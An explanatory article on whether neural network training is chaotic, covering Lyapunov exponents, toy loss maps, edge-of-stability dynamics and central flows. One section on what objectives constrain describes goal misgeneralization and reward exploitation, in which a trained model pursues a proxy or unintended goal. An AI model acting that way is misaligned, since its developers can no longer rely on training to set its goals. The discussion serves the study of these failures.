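# Is neural network training chaotic, and does the training objective control what a network learns?

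## How a network is trained, and what chaotic, complex and constrained mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of its simple processing units affects the next. Training is an automatic procedure for setting the weights. It usually starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to improve a chosen score, called the training objective. Designers choose the objective directly, but they influence the network's later behaviour only indirectly, through the objective, the data and the design of the network.

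Does a tiny disturbance early in training grow until the weights follow a completely different path, as happens in the weather, or does it die out, as it does for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl? And once training has brought the objective to a good value, how much of the network's behaviour does that value determine?

### Training as a repeated step

Take a network far smaller than any in use. It judges whether a tomato is ripe from two measurements, redness r and softness s, and its output is w₁r + w₂s, where w₁ and w₂ are its only weights. Suppose that every ripe tomato in the training data has r = s = 1 and every unripe one r = s = 0, and that the correct outputs are 1 and 0. The loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, can then be L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². (Unripe tomatoes add nothing to it, because the output for them is 0 whatever the weights.) The gradient ∇L lists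 how steeply the loss rises as each weight rises; here both entries equal w₁ + w₂ − 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The symbol θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. With w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, both entries of the gradient are −0.7, so one step gives w₁ = 0.27 and w₂ = 0.17, and the loss falls from 0.245 to about 0.157. Further steps bring the sum of the weights closer to 1, where the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

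Mathematicians call a rule like this, which takes its last output as its next input, an iterated map. The training map turns the current weights into the next weights, and the resulting sequence of weights is a trajectory. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, applied this view to a small network that sorts iris flowers into three species. The network has 83 adjustable numbers, so its trajectory is a path through a space of 83 dimensions. General-purpose AI models have billions or trillions of these numbers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

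At that scale it costs too much to compute the gradient over all the data at every step. Developers use a small random sample instead, a mini-batch, and the method becomes stochastic gradient descent. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, write the update as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (η/b) Σ ∇lᵢ(θ(t))

where the sum runs over the b examples in the current mini-batch and lᵢ is the loss on example i. The map now changes slightly from step to step, because the mini-batch does. A computer produces these random choices, along with the random starting weights, from a single number, the seed. Anyone who reuses the seed gets the same choices again. The run is then deterministic, at least on hardware that always does its arithmetic in the same way; graphics processors, which most developers use for speed, often do not.

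Large language models are trained in several stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights with narrower data. Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, where the objective is to increase a reward. The reward is a score for the model's outputs, which may reflect human preferences or an automatic check of, for example, a mathematical answer. The objective changes between stages, but each stage repeats a small update to the weights. Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because the model's outputs become part of what it trains on next.

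### Chaos, randomness and complexity

Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially on average. A textbook example with one variable is the logistic map, x(t+1) = αx(t)(1 − x(t)), which keeps x between 0 and 1. With α = 2, every sequence that starts strictly between those limits converges to 0.5. With α = 4, almost every starting value produces a sequence that wanders over the whole interval and never repeats. A small gap between two starting values then doubles at each step on average, so a gap of one part in a billion grows as wide as the interval in about thirty steps. Changing α alone produces this difference, which is why researchers who look for chaos in training vary the learning rate first.

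The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d(0) apart, their distance after t steps is roughly d(0)e^(λt). They separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative; for the logistic map at α = 4, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Danovski and colleagues estimated the exponent for their iris network by training it from one set of starting weights and then from many slightly shifted copies. At each step they measured the distance between the original and each copy by adding up the absolute differences between their weights, and they calculated how fast the average distance grew. The calculation has to stop once the distance is as large as the region in which the trajectories move, because it cannot grow further.

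A system can have a positive Lyapunov exponent without being chaotic. If the learning rate of the tomato network is raised to 1.1, each step overshoots so far that it multiplies the error w₁ + w₂ − 1 by −1.2. Two runs whose weights start with slightly different sums then separate exponentially, with λ about 0.18, but the weights predictably grow without limit. The definition includes the word "bounded" to exclude such cases. *Chaos* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a precise definition, though a positive Lyapunov exponent is the most popular criterion. The entry also notes that one can fit an exponential to any growth in uncertainty, so in experiments on networks, a gap that widens for a while in noisy data is weak evidence of chaos.

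Chaos is also different from randomness. It amplifies existing differences between runs, even ones as small as a rounding error, but doesn't add new ones. A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds may end far apart only because they began far apart. To test for chaos, an experimenter has to keep the seed and everything else fixed, change one weight very slightly, and measure whether the gap between the original and changed runs grows.

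An attractor is a state or set of states on which trajectories converge. It can be a single point, a repeating loop, or the never-repeating pattern typical of chaos. Its basin of attraction contains all the starting points that lead to it. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, where all surface water flows to the lowest point. For a network, the basin is the set of starting weights that lead to the same final outcome. Ly and Gong point out that chaos makes the exact path hard to predict but often leaves the broad outcome predictable, since the motion stays near one attractor. The outcome is hard to predict when there are several attractors and the border between their basins is intricate, because a small change in the starting point can then lead to a different attractor. This sensitivity can exist without chaos. For example, a slight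 push can determine which valley a ball on a mountain ridge rolls into, even if the ball rolls smoothly all the way down.

A complex system has many interacting parts, feedback between them and no central control, and its overall behaviour is hard to infer from the parts. The term has no standard definition, as *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) acknowledges. The formal criteria matter mainly to the argument that such systems are hard to control. Complexity and chaos can occur separately. The logistic map is chaotic with a single variable, and a system of many parts can settle into a steady state.

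### What an objective can constrain

The claim that the objective constrains what a network does can be modest or very strong. The most modest version is only that, after successful training, the network scores well on the training inputs. This is hard to dispute, since developers can measure the score directly. In the tomato network, any two weights that add up to 1 give a good score on those inputs.

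A stronger claim is that the same holds for new inputs of the same kind, such as next week's tomatoes from the same field. Developers check this by holding back part of the data for testing. Danovski and colleagues trained on 120 flowers and tested on another 30. A good result on held-back data supports the claim, but it measures only average performance. Two networks can each get 95 per cent of the new cases right and make their mistakes on different ones.

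The strongest claim covers off-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input that training did not contain. Suppose the grower adds a variety that stays green when ripe. Its ripe fruit has r = 0 and s = 1, so the correct output is still 1, but the network's output is w₂. Training fixed the sum of the weights but not w₂. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation, in which two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on inductive biases, which are the built-in tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions.

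This strongest claim also covers any goal that the network pursues on unfamiliar inputs. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing a certain task well in a given setting, whether or not the network represents the goal internally or desires it. In this sense, training on an objective does not guarantee that a model will pursue that objective on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the model may instead pursue a proxy, something that went along with the objective during training.

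Unwanted goals can arise in two ways. One is through a misspecified objective, which itself rewards something other than what its designers wanted. For example, a call centre that pays its staff for each call they finish might find them hanging up on difficult customers. Language models have a mild form of this problem from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that predicting the next word only partly aligns with the aim of giving people accurate and helpful information.

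Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network trained on a correct objective competently pursues an unintended goal on new inputs. For example, a pupil might practise on multiple-choice papers in which the right answer always happens to be the longest. The teacher marks every paper correctly, but the pupil learns to pick the longest answer, gets full marks in practice and fails the real examination, where length is unrelated to correctness. A pupil who panics and hands in a blank sheet also fails, but this is not the same kind of failure, because the pupil has not competently pursued a wrong goal.

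One can tell the two problems apart by checking how the original objective scores the bad behaviour. The call centre's bonus scheme still pays for the calls cut short, whereas the teacher's marking scheme gives the examination paper a low mark. Both problems can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, but they have opposite implications for whether the objective controls what a network learns. When a network exploits a badly chosen reward, the objective has shaped its behaviour effectively, and the remedy is a better objective. Goal misgeneralization is evidence against the claim that a correct objective determines how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

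### Why neither question settles the other

Weather is the standard example of chaos. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a given day several weeks ahead, yet climate scientists make projections decades ahead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, explains why in *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007). Slightly different conditions early on might change the day a storm arrives or the path it takes, but the average temperature and rainfall for that region and period would be about the same. A weather forecast depends mostly on the present state of the atmosphere, while a climate projection depends mostly on boundary conditions that barely change from day to day, such as the composition of the air, the position of mountain ranges and the Earth's orbit. RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate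 scientists, makes the same point with a pot of boiling water. Nobody can predict where the next bubble will rise, but the water boils at 100 °C at normal pressure and at about 90 °C at an altitude of 2,500 metres.

Chaos in training would therefore not by itself prevent developers from controlling what a network learns. The exact weights could be as unpredictable as the bubbles while the finished network's accuracy was as predictable as the temperature. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is true of networks. The comparison is also limited, because climate scientists are good at predicting averages, while a developer who worries about one rare and harmful response needs to predict something more like a single storm.

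Even when training is not chaotic, the objective may not control what the network learns, as the tomato network shows. Both entries of its gradient are always equal, so both weights move by the same amount at every step and the difference between them never changes. At a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at (0.2, 0.1) ends at (0.55, 0.45), and one that starts at (2, 0) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Small differences between runs do not grow. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but for a ripe green tomato they output 0.45 and −0.5, when the right answer is 1. Adding ripe green tomatoes to the training data would fix this, because the loss would then reach zero only at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

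Evidence on real networks comes in several forms. Mathematical analysis of small models can establish that chaos is possible and identify its causes. Twin training runs and comparisons across random seeds measure how much larger networks vary and what stays the same. Experiments on learned goals and on fine-tuning test how far an objective determines behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Failures of large models in use show that something went wrong but seldom why. Analogies with other complex systems can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it.

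## When gradient descent on a fixed loss becomes chaotic

The tomato network's weights converge at a learning rate of 0.1 and grow without limit at 1.1, although the loss function is the same in both cases. A short calculation gives the learning rate at which the behavior changes.

### The stability threshold

Suppose that a network has a single weight w and that its loss is a parabola, L(w) = ½S(w − m)². The loss is lowest at w = m, and S is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as w moves. The gradient is S(w − m). One step of gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, so it turns the error w − m into

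(w − m) − ηS(w − m) = (1 − ηS)(w − m)

Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηS. If ηS is between 0 and 1, the weight approaches m from one side. If ηS is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative and each step overshoots m but lands closer to it than before. Once S exceeds 2/η, each step lands farther from m than the last, and the error grows without bound.

The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Close to a minimum, the error grows in at least one direction if the sharpness is above 2/η. The tomato network has an eigenvalue of 2 for raising both weights together and 0 for raising one while lowering the other. Its threshold is therefore η = 1,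 and at η = 1.1 the multiplier is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, as in the earlier example.

This growth is unbounded, so it is not yet chaos. Because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere, the growth never reverses once it starts. Reversing the growth requires a loss with a more complicated shape.

### One weight and two valleys

The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. Its slope is w³ − w, so the training map is

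w → w − η(w³ − w) = (1 + η)w − ηw³

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) uses this map as a toy model of training and computes how its behavior changes as the learning rate η rises. The curvature of the loss is 3w² − 1, which equals 2 at both minima, so the minima should attract nearby weights as long as η is below 1.

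At η = 0.5, a run that starts at 0.5 passes through 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 on its way to 1, and one that starts at −0.5 settles on −1. At η = 1 the minima become unstable. At η = 1.2 the weight ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, on either side of the minimum at 1. As η increases from about 1.24, the cycle takes four steps to repeat, then eight, then sixteen, and near η = 1.3 it stops repeating. Beyond that point the training is chaotic, except in narrow ranges of learning rates that give regular cycles again. Above about 1.6 the steps are long enough to carry the weight over the hump between the minima, so a single run visits both valleys.

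At η = 2 the map is w → 3w − 2w³, and it has an exact solution. For any w between −√2 and √2 there is an angle a such that w = √2 sin a. Substituting this, and using the identity sin 3a = 3 sin a − 4 sin³ a, gives

3√2 sin a − 4√2 sin³ a = √2 sin 3a

One step of gradient descent therefore triples the angle, a → 3a. A small difference in angle between two runs also triples at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, or about 1.10. A difference of 10⁻⁶ grows to about 0.5 in twelve steps, because 3¹² is 531,441. The weight stays between −√2 and √2, since a sine is always between −1 and 1. A run that starts at 0.5 goes to 1.25, −0.16, −0.46, −1.19 and −0.21, and never settles.

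The average loss over a long run is still easy to predict. From almost every starting point it is 1/8, halfway between the loss at the minima (0) and at the top of the hump (1/4). But the run produces no lasting learning, because it stays near a minimum only briefly each time. Above η = 2, almost every run escapes to infinity.

The loss was fixed and only the learning rate changed. Chaos is therefore a property of the training map, which depends on both. A chaotic training run is not evidence that the designers chose a bad objective.

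A somewhat more realistic model has two layers with one weight each, u and v, whose product is trained to equal a target y with the loss ½(uv − y)². If u = v and y = 1, each weight follows exactly the cubic map above. Liang and Montúfar (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, analyse this model and its extension to vectors of weights. They prove that when η is below 1/|y|, almost every starting point inside a certain bounded region leads to a minimum, and that chaos appears at the region's border. They measure the chaos by counting distinguishable trajectories, whose number grows at least as fast as 3ᴺ over N steps.

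Near that border, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can lead training to a very different minimum. Even a tiny region of starting weights there leads to minima whose sharpness ranges from the lowest possible value to 2/η. All of these minima have zero loss, so the objective doesn't determine which one training reaches. At such large steps, no simple tendency of the training method, such as a preference for small weights, determines it either. Liang and Montúfar also add a common penalty on large weights. With this penalty and small steps, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point. Near the border, it may converge to either the nearest or the farthest minimum, and the border itself becomes a fractal, which makes it hard to tell whether a run will converge at all.

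### Exponents measured in networks

Experiments on real networks can estimate the exponent but can't prove it will stay positive. Danovski and colleagues shifted the starting weights of their iris network by at most 10⁻⁸ and trained it without mini-batches, which removed that source of randomness. At η = 0.01 the gap between runs fluctuated and slowly widened but didn't grow exponentially, whether the initial shift was 10⁻² or 10⁻¹⁴. At η = 1 most starting points led to an early phase of exponential growth. The average exponent was about 0.33, so the gap doubled about every two steps, but the network still learned its task. At η = 5 the loss switched between a nearly regular three-step cycle and erratic bursts, and the network classified flowers about as well as random guessing.

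Danovski and colleagues tried 500 starting points, but the figure of 0.33 excludes the roughly one in ten that had a poor exponential fit or an exponent below 0.05. It describes the runs in which the gap grew exponentially, and it probably overstates the average over all 500.

Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a larger network, with 50,890 adjustable numbers, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At η = 10, the gap grew exponentially for about 30 steps. The exponent averaged 0.68 over 50 starting points, so the gap nearly doubled at every step. Over 30 steps, that rate multiplies a difference by roughly 700 million. A shift of 10⁻⁸, smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, can therefore become as large as the weights.

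Jiménez-González and colleagues also recorded how many steps the network needed to classify 90 per cent of the test digits correctly. Training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the rate at which almost every starting point had begun to show exponential growth. They found a similar pattern with other activation functions (the formulas that processing units apply to their inputs), an extra layer, a penalty on large weights and two other datasets. They interpret this to mean that chaos early in training helps the network search widely before it settles.

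The measurements don't establish that interpretation. A higher learning rate also makes each step longer, which speeds up training until overshooting starts to waste steps. The learning rate that trains the network fastest could therefore be near the onset of instability even if chaos contributed nothing. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to reduce the chaos without changing the learning rate.

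In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (2022), Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf use "chaotic" to mean sensitive to initial conditions, and acknowledge in a footnote that a stricter definition would require bounded motion. They test for this sensitivity one training step at a time. Along a direction with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies a small gap between two runs by 1 − ηh, so the gap grows if h is above 2/η or negative. Where the curvature is negative, the loss bends downwards on both sides, as it does on a ridge, and two runs on opposite sides move apart at any learning rate.

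The second condition is much weaker than chaos, as the two-valley loss shows. The curvature at its hump is −1, so at η = 0.5 the gap between runs that start at 10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶ grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step at first. After about 35 steps, one run is near 1 and the other is near −1, and they stay there. As with the ball on the mountain ridge, the early growth is exponential and the outcome depends on a tiny difference in starting point, but the motion is not chaotic in the strict sense.

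Herrmann and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, and calculated the full Hessian at every step. Almost all the growth of small differences came from negative curvature, since curvatures above 2/η were practically absent for most of training. They then removed the part of each update that lay along directions of negative curvature. The networks got stuck at a much lower accuracy, whereas removing the directions of positive curvature did little harm. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that training requires local chaos. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training requires movement along directions of negative curvature. Such movement amplifies small differences, but it is also a good way to lower the loss, and the experiment does not show which of these effects the networks needed.

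Other researchers use "chaos" to describe how a signal changes inside a network whose weights are fixed. In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) applied one layer of a network repeatedly to its own output, starting from two almost identical inputs. They called the layer ordered if the difference between the signals died out, and chaotic if it grew to a fixed size. They were tracking a change to an input over passes through a layer, whereas researchers who study chaotic training track a change to a weight over training updates. A result about one kind of chaos is therefore no evidence about the other, and the two can even change in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues' layer began in the ordered phase and moved towards the chaotic one during training, while the exponents that Herrmann and colleagues measured for the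 weights began above zero and fell towards it.

### Why the chaos is transient

Strictly, a Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinitely many steps, but training runs end, and those that converge stop amplifying differences well before then. If the gap between two runs grows by a factor of 10⁸ in the first 30 steps and then stays the same, the exponent is 0.61 over those 30 steps, 0.006 over 3,000 steps, and zero over an infinite run. By the strict definition, such a run is not chaotic, even though predicting its final weights would require knowing its starting weights to eight or more decimal places.

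Transient chaos is irregular, sensitive motion that lasts for a limited time before a system settles into simpler behavior. In a pinball machine, for example, a small change in the launch can greatly change the ball's path between the pins, but the ball eventually drops into a pocket and stays there. The networks that learned fit this description. In the MNIST experiments, the exponential phase lasted only the first few dozen steps.

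Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, followed the same MNIST network to the end of its runs. They compressed each set of weights into a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between the weights at different times in a run as closely as possible. In the compressed runs, the exponent again rose with the learning rate. In one example at η = 10, two nearly identical runs separated exponentially for 24 steps, then levelled off at different values.

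The learning rate also determined how much those final values varied. For each rate, Jiménez-González and colleagues compared one run with 25 slightly shifted copies. Below a rate of about 7.5, all 26 runs ended close together, and above it they spread out widely. Individual final values were then unpredictable, but they still followed a statistical pattern. At η = 10, the team trained 250 copies from each of ten starting points and divided the spacings between neighbouring final values by their group's average. These scaled spacings had the same distribution in all ten groups.

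Other work also places the sensitive phase at the start of training. *The Butterfly Effect*, by Altintas, Kwok and Rolnick, describes an initial chaotic phase in which small disturbances make identical networks diverge. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that disturbances early in training lead to networks that compute different functions. It also reports that a network's response to weight changes shifts rapidly in this period and then stabilises.

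Runs can keep separating after the exponential phase ends. Herrmann and colleagues found that the distance between their networks kept increasing after accuracy had levelled off, roughly as a steady drift plus a random walk. Danovski and colleagues saw a similar drift at their lowest learning rate, where there was no exponential phase. They suggest that the loss causes it. The usual classification loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, so the weights keep growing after the answers are right, and in slightly different runs they grow in slightly different directions. This slow separation is probably not chaos of any kind.

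The iris network at η = 5 came closest to lasting chaos in these experiments, and it was also the one that failed to learn. The cubic map at η = 2 has the same defect. A run that remains chaotic keeps leaving the minima it reaches, so developers would normally notice the problem in the loss and lower the learning rate.

### From small networks to large ones

The one-step calculation holds for a network of any size with a smooth loss, because it uses only the learning rate and the local curvature. The learning rates at which training becomes unstable differ between networks, because stability depends on the product of learning rate and sharpness. Danovski and colleagues point out that shallow networks on easy tasks tend to have low sharpness, so they need unusually high rates to become unstable. Even a rate of 0.001 is past the threshold wherever the sharpness is above 2,000. In the MNIST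 network, at learning rates (η) of 7.5 and 10, the sharpness settled close to 2/η, the regime known as the edge of stability.

Part of the mechanism behind the chaos is also general. In the cubic map at η = 2, three different weights usually lead to the same next weight, so a step stretches the range of weights and folds it back over itself. Liang and Montúfar prove that a related kind of folding occurs in networks of any depth and width with polynomial activation functions, for all but a finite number of learning rates. Their proof does not show that the folded region covers itself again, which the argument for chaos also needs. They did find signs of chaos in a three-layer network that sorted photographs into two classes. The final sharpness changed smoothly with the learning rate at lower rates, but at higher rates tiny changes in the rate made the sharpness jump across almost the whole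 range below 2/η.

Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that chaos should be common in real networks, because it appears with a single weight and real networks have losses with far more complicated shapes. This is plausible, but their largest test used a network with 789,258 adjustable numbers, on a photograph task with a target accuracy of only 30 per cent. General-purpose models are at least thousands of times larger. The measured exponents don't establish a trend with size either, because the value doubled from the iris network to the digit network, but the learning rate, the data and the activation function also changed.

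Most of the experiments above also differ from large-model training because they used the whole dataset at every step and a constant learning rate. Developers of large models use mini-batches and usually vary the rate during a run. Jiménez-González and colleagues list both as open problems. Lowering the rate raises the threshold 2/η, which should reduce the overshooting that positive curvature causes, though two runs on either side of a ridge will still separate. Mini-batches don't seem to remove the sensitivity early in training, since Herrmann and colleagues used them and still found positive exponents then. But their networks were also small, because computing the full Hessian takes so much computation.

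None of these experiments measured an exponent in a large language model. The estimate for the digit network at one learning rate took 300 runs: one from each of 50 starting points, plus five from shifted copies of each. A developer could make the measurement with little compute by running only the opening steps, where the exponential growth occurs. That would show how fast the weights separate, but not whether the finished models would behave differently.

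## Training at the edge of stability: erratic steps, predictable averages

On a parabola with curvature above 2/η, gradient descent diverges. Yet the handwritten-digit network trained successfully at high learning rates with its sharpness close to 2/η. This is typical when every step uses the gradient over all the data. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness throughout training on many kinds of network and task, and found the same two phases in almost all of them.

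While the sharpness is below 2/η, it tends to rise, which is called progressive sharpening. In one image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. At ordinary learning rates, it reaches 2/η long before it gets that high, then stops rising and stays at or just above 2/η. In this second phase, called the edge of stability, the loss jumps up and down from step to step but still falls over longer stretches.

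A developer could avoid the second phase by choosing a very low learning rate, but training would take more steps. One small network in the study needed 3,700 steps at a rate low enough to keep the sharpness under the threshold, and 1,000 at a higher rate. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers judged the rates that would keep sharpness under the threshold to be unreasonably low.

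### One run in detail

In a typical run from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10. The learning rate was 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200.

The sharpness climbed to 200 near step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, overshooting by a little more each time. The first swings were tiny, so the loss rose only after a delay. (In an earlier run at the same learning rate, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw the loss spike about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200.) After the loss rose, the sharpness dropped quickly to below 200, the oscillation died down, and the sharpness started to climb again.

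The cycle repeated for the rest of training. Near step 3,600, the curvature in a second direction reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated in two directions at once.

### Why the run does not diverge

Unlike a parabola, a network's loss has curvature that varies with the weights, and the oscillation moves the weights to where the curvature is lower. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains how this happens and gives the effect its name.

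Two weights are enough to show it. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions a loss of this form as the simplest candidate:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 10y

The loss describes a valley. The weight x is the distance from the valley floor and y is the position along it. The curvature across the valley equals y, so the valley narrows as y increases, and the term −10y makes the floor slope down towards the narrow end. With η = 0.01, one step of gradient descent gives

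x → (1 − 0.01y)x

y → y + 0.1 − 0.005x²

Near the floor x² is negligible, so y rises by 0.1 per step, which is progressive sharpening. When y passes 200, x starts to grow at every step, changing sign each time. If x is 0.01 at that moment, the swings have reached only 1.2 a hundred steps later, when y is about 210. After 113 steps they are close to 4.5, the size at which 0.005x² equals 0.1, and larger swings lower y. The curvature y falls back through 200 around step 131, when the swings peak at nearly 19, and reaches its minimum of about 187 near step 147. The swings are then shrinking fast, and y can start to climb again.

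Training recovers because the push on y depends on x². Left and right swings cancel out in x, but x² is positive for both, so both push y in the same direction.

The same thing happens in any smooth loss. Let w be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

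The first term on the right is the ordinary gradient at the centre, and the second produces the back-and-forth motion. The third comes from the third-order part of the loss, which textbook analyses omit by stopping at second order. This term contains ∇S, the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent subtracts the term, so every swing includes a small step towards lower sharpness.

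Damian and colleagues reduced the cycle to two quantities, the size of the swings, x, and the excess of the sharpness over 2/η. The swings grow in proportion to the excess. The excess grows at a rate α − ½βx², where α measures how strongly going downhill raises the sharpness and β is the squared length of ∇S. The excess stops changing when x² = 2α/β, which is 20 in the valley above. After a change of variables, these are the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Sharpness corresponds to the prey because it makes the swings grow, and large swings then reduce it.

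Damian and colleagues used this to prove that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, the run stays close to the path of a different procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that only one direction is unstable and that the sharpness tends to rise.

An experiment by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues supports the idea of a ceiling. They trained a network with a threshold of 200 until it reached the edge of stability, then lowered the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness began to rise at once and levelled off at the new threshold. The loss function had not changed, so the old ceiling must have come from the learning rate.

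Whether this motion counts as chaos depends on how many directions are unstable. Damian and colleagues call the dynamics "far from being chaotic", and their simplified equations support this when only one direction is unstable. In continuous time, those equations produce closed loops, and a smooth flow in two variables cannot be chaotic. The timing of a loss spike still depends on a value of x that is otherwise far too small to matter. In the valley example, the peak comes roughly 20 steps later if x is 0.001 rather than 0.01 when y passes 200.

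More often, several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe the resulting dynamics as "complex and often chaotic", because oscillations in each direction affect the curvature in the others, and the number of interacting quantities grows with the square of the number of unstable directions. This is a plausible reason to expect chaos, but it is not a measurement of a Lyapunov exponent.

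### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues looked for the smooth path through the middle of the swings instead of predicting the swings themselves. They call this path the central flow.

To find it, they averaged the gradient formula above over many swings. The term xSu disappears, because the displacements to either side cancel. The average of x² does not disappear. It is the variance of the oscillation, written σ². With one unstable direction the path follows the differential equation

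dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here w is the averaged position of the weights and t counts training steps. The first term alone describes gradient flow, the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The second term represents the lasting effect of the oscillation as a steady push towards lower sharpness, whereas in the real run sharpness drops suddenly.

The variance is still unknown at this point. Cohen, Damian and colleagues fixed it by requiring that the sharpness stay at exactly 2/η once it gets there, as it roughly does in experiments. Only one value achieves this:

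σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|²

This is the balance point 2α/β again. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow equals gradient flow. At the threshold, the second term removes exactly the part of the downhill motion that would raise the sharpness. In the two-weight valley that is all of the motion, so y stays at 200, but a network has thousands of other directions in which the loss can keep falling.

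When several directions are unstable, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². The principle is the same, but finding the matrix requires solving an optimisation problem at every moment.

The flow also explains the jagged loss curve. The average training loss is approximately the loss at the centre plus σ²/η, because the weights oscillate between the valley walls instead of staying on the floor. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, an oscillation variance of σ² = 0.001 adds 0.1 to the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues proved that the loss at the centre never rises along the flow, so the training loss can spike while the loss at the centre is still falling.

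They tested the flow on six kinds of network. A convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer classified CIFAR-10 images, while an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. In each test the flow and the real optimiser started from the same weights. The flow's predicted loss closely followed the smoothed loss curve of gradient descent across these networks and at several learning rates. Its weights generally stayed close to the optimiser's, whereas those of gradient flow drifted away after the threshold. In the vision transformer, the flow also predicted the variance of the swings in three directions at once, although the individual swings looked erratic.

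The method also worked for RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. There, oscillation has a second stabilising effect because it makes the gradients larger, which shortens the steps and so raises the sharpness at which training stays stable. The RMSProp flow also predicted the loss curves well, though it followed the weights somewhat less closely than the gradient descent flow did.

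Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, independently checked the central flow on three image networks with between about 30,000 and 157,000 parameters. For gradient descent, the central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillation than gradient flow. In a longer run, its error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and doubled again when a third did, but it remained more accurate than gradient flow. These tests covered a few thousand steps around the threshold crossing rather than whole training runs, and the flows started from weights the real run had already reached.

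### Firmer foundations and finer detail

The original derivation is informal. It averages over "many swings" without saying how many, and it assumes that the sharpness stays at the threshold rather than deriving that it does. Work in 2026 addressed both points.

Berthier looked for conditions under which the averaging becomes exact. He split the loss into a steep valley and a gentle slope along its floor, with a small number ε setting how gentle the slope is. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The weights swing across the valley at every step, one cycle of rising and falling sharpness takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, a cycle takes about 100 steps and movement along the floor takes about 10,000. Many cycles can then be averaged before the centre has moved far, and the central flow is the limit as ε goes to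 zero.

Berthier presents this as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because his method matches terms by size without bounding the terms it omits. He must also assume that the limiting path never exceeds the sharpness threshold, and he notes that this fails for some artificial losses. The derivation therefore clarifies when averaging should work but still needs the second assumption. It also extends the predator-and-prey equations to several unstable directions, a case Damian and colleagues left open, and explains why the fluctuations persist there.

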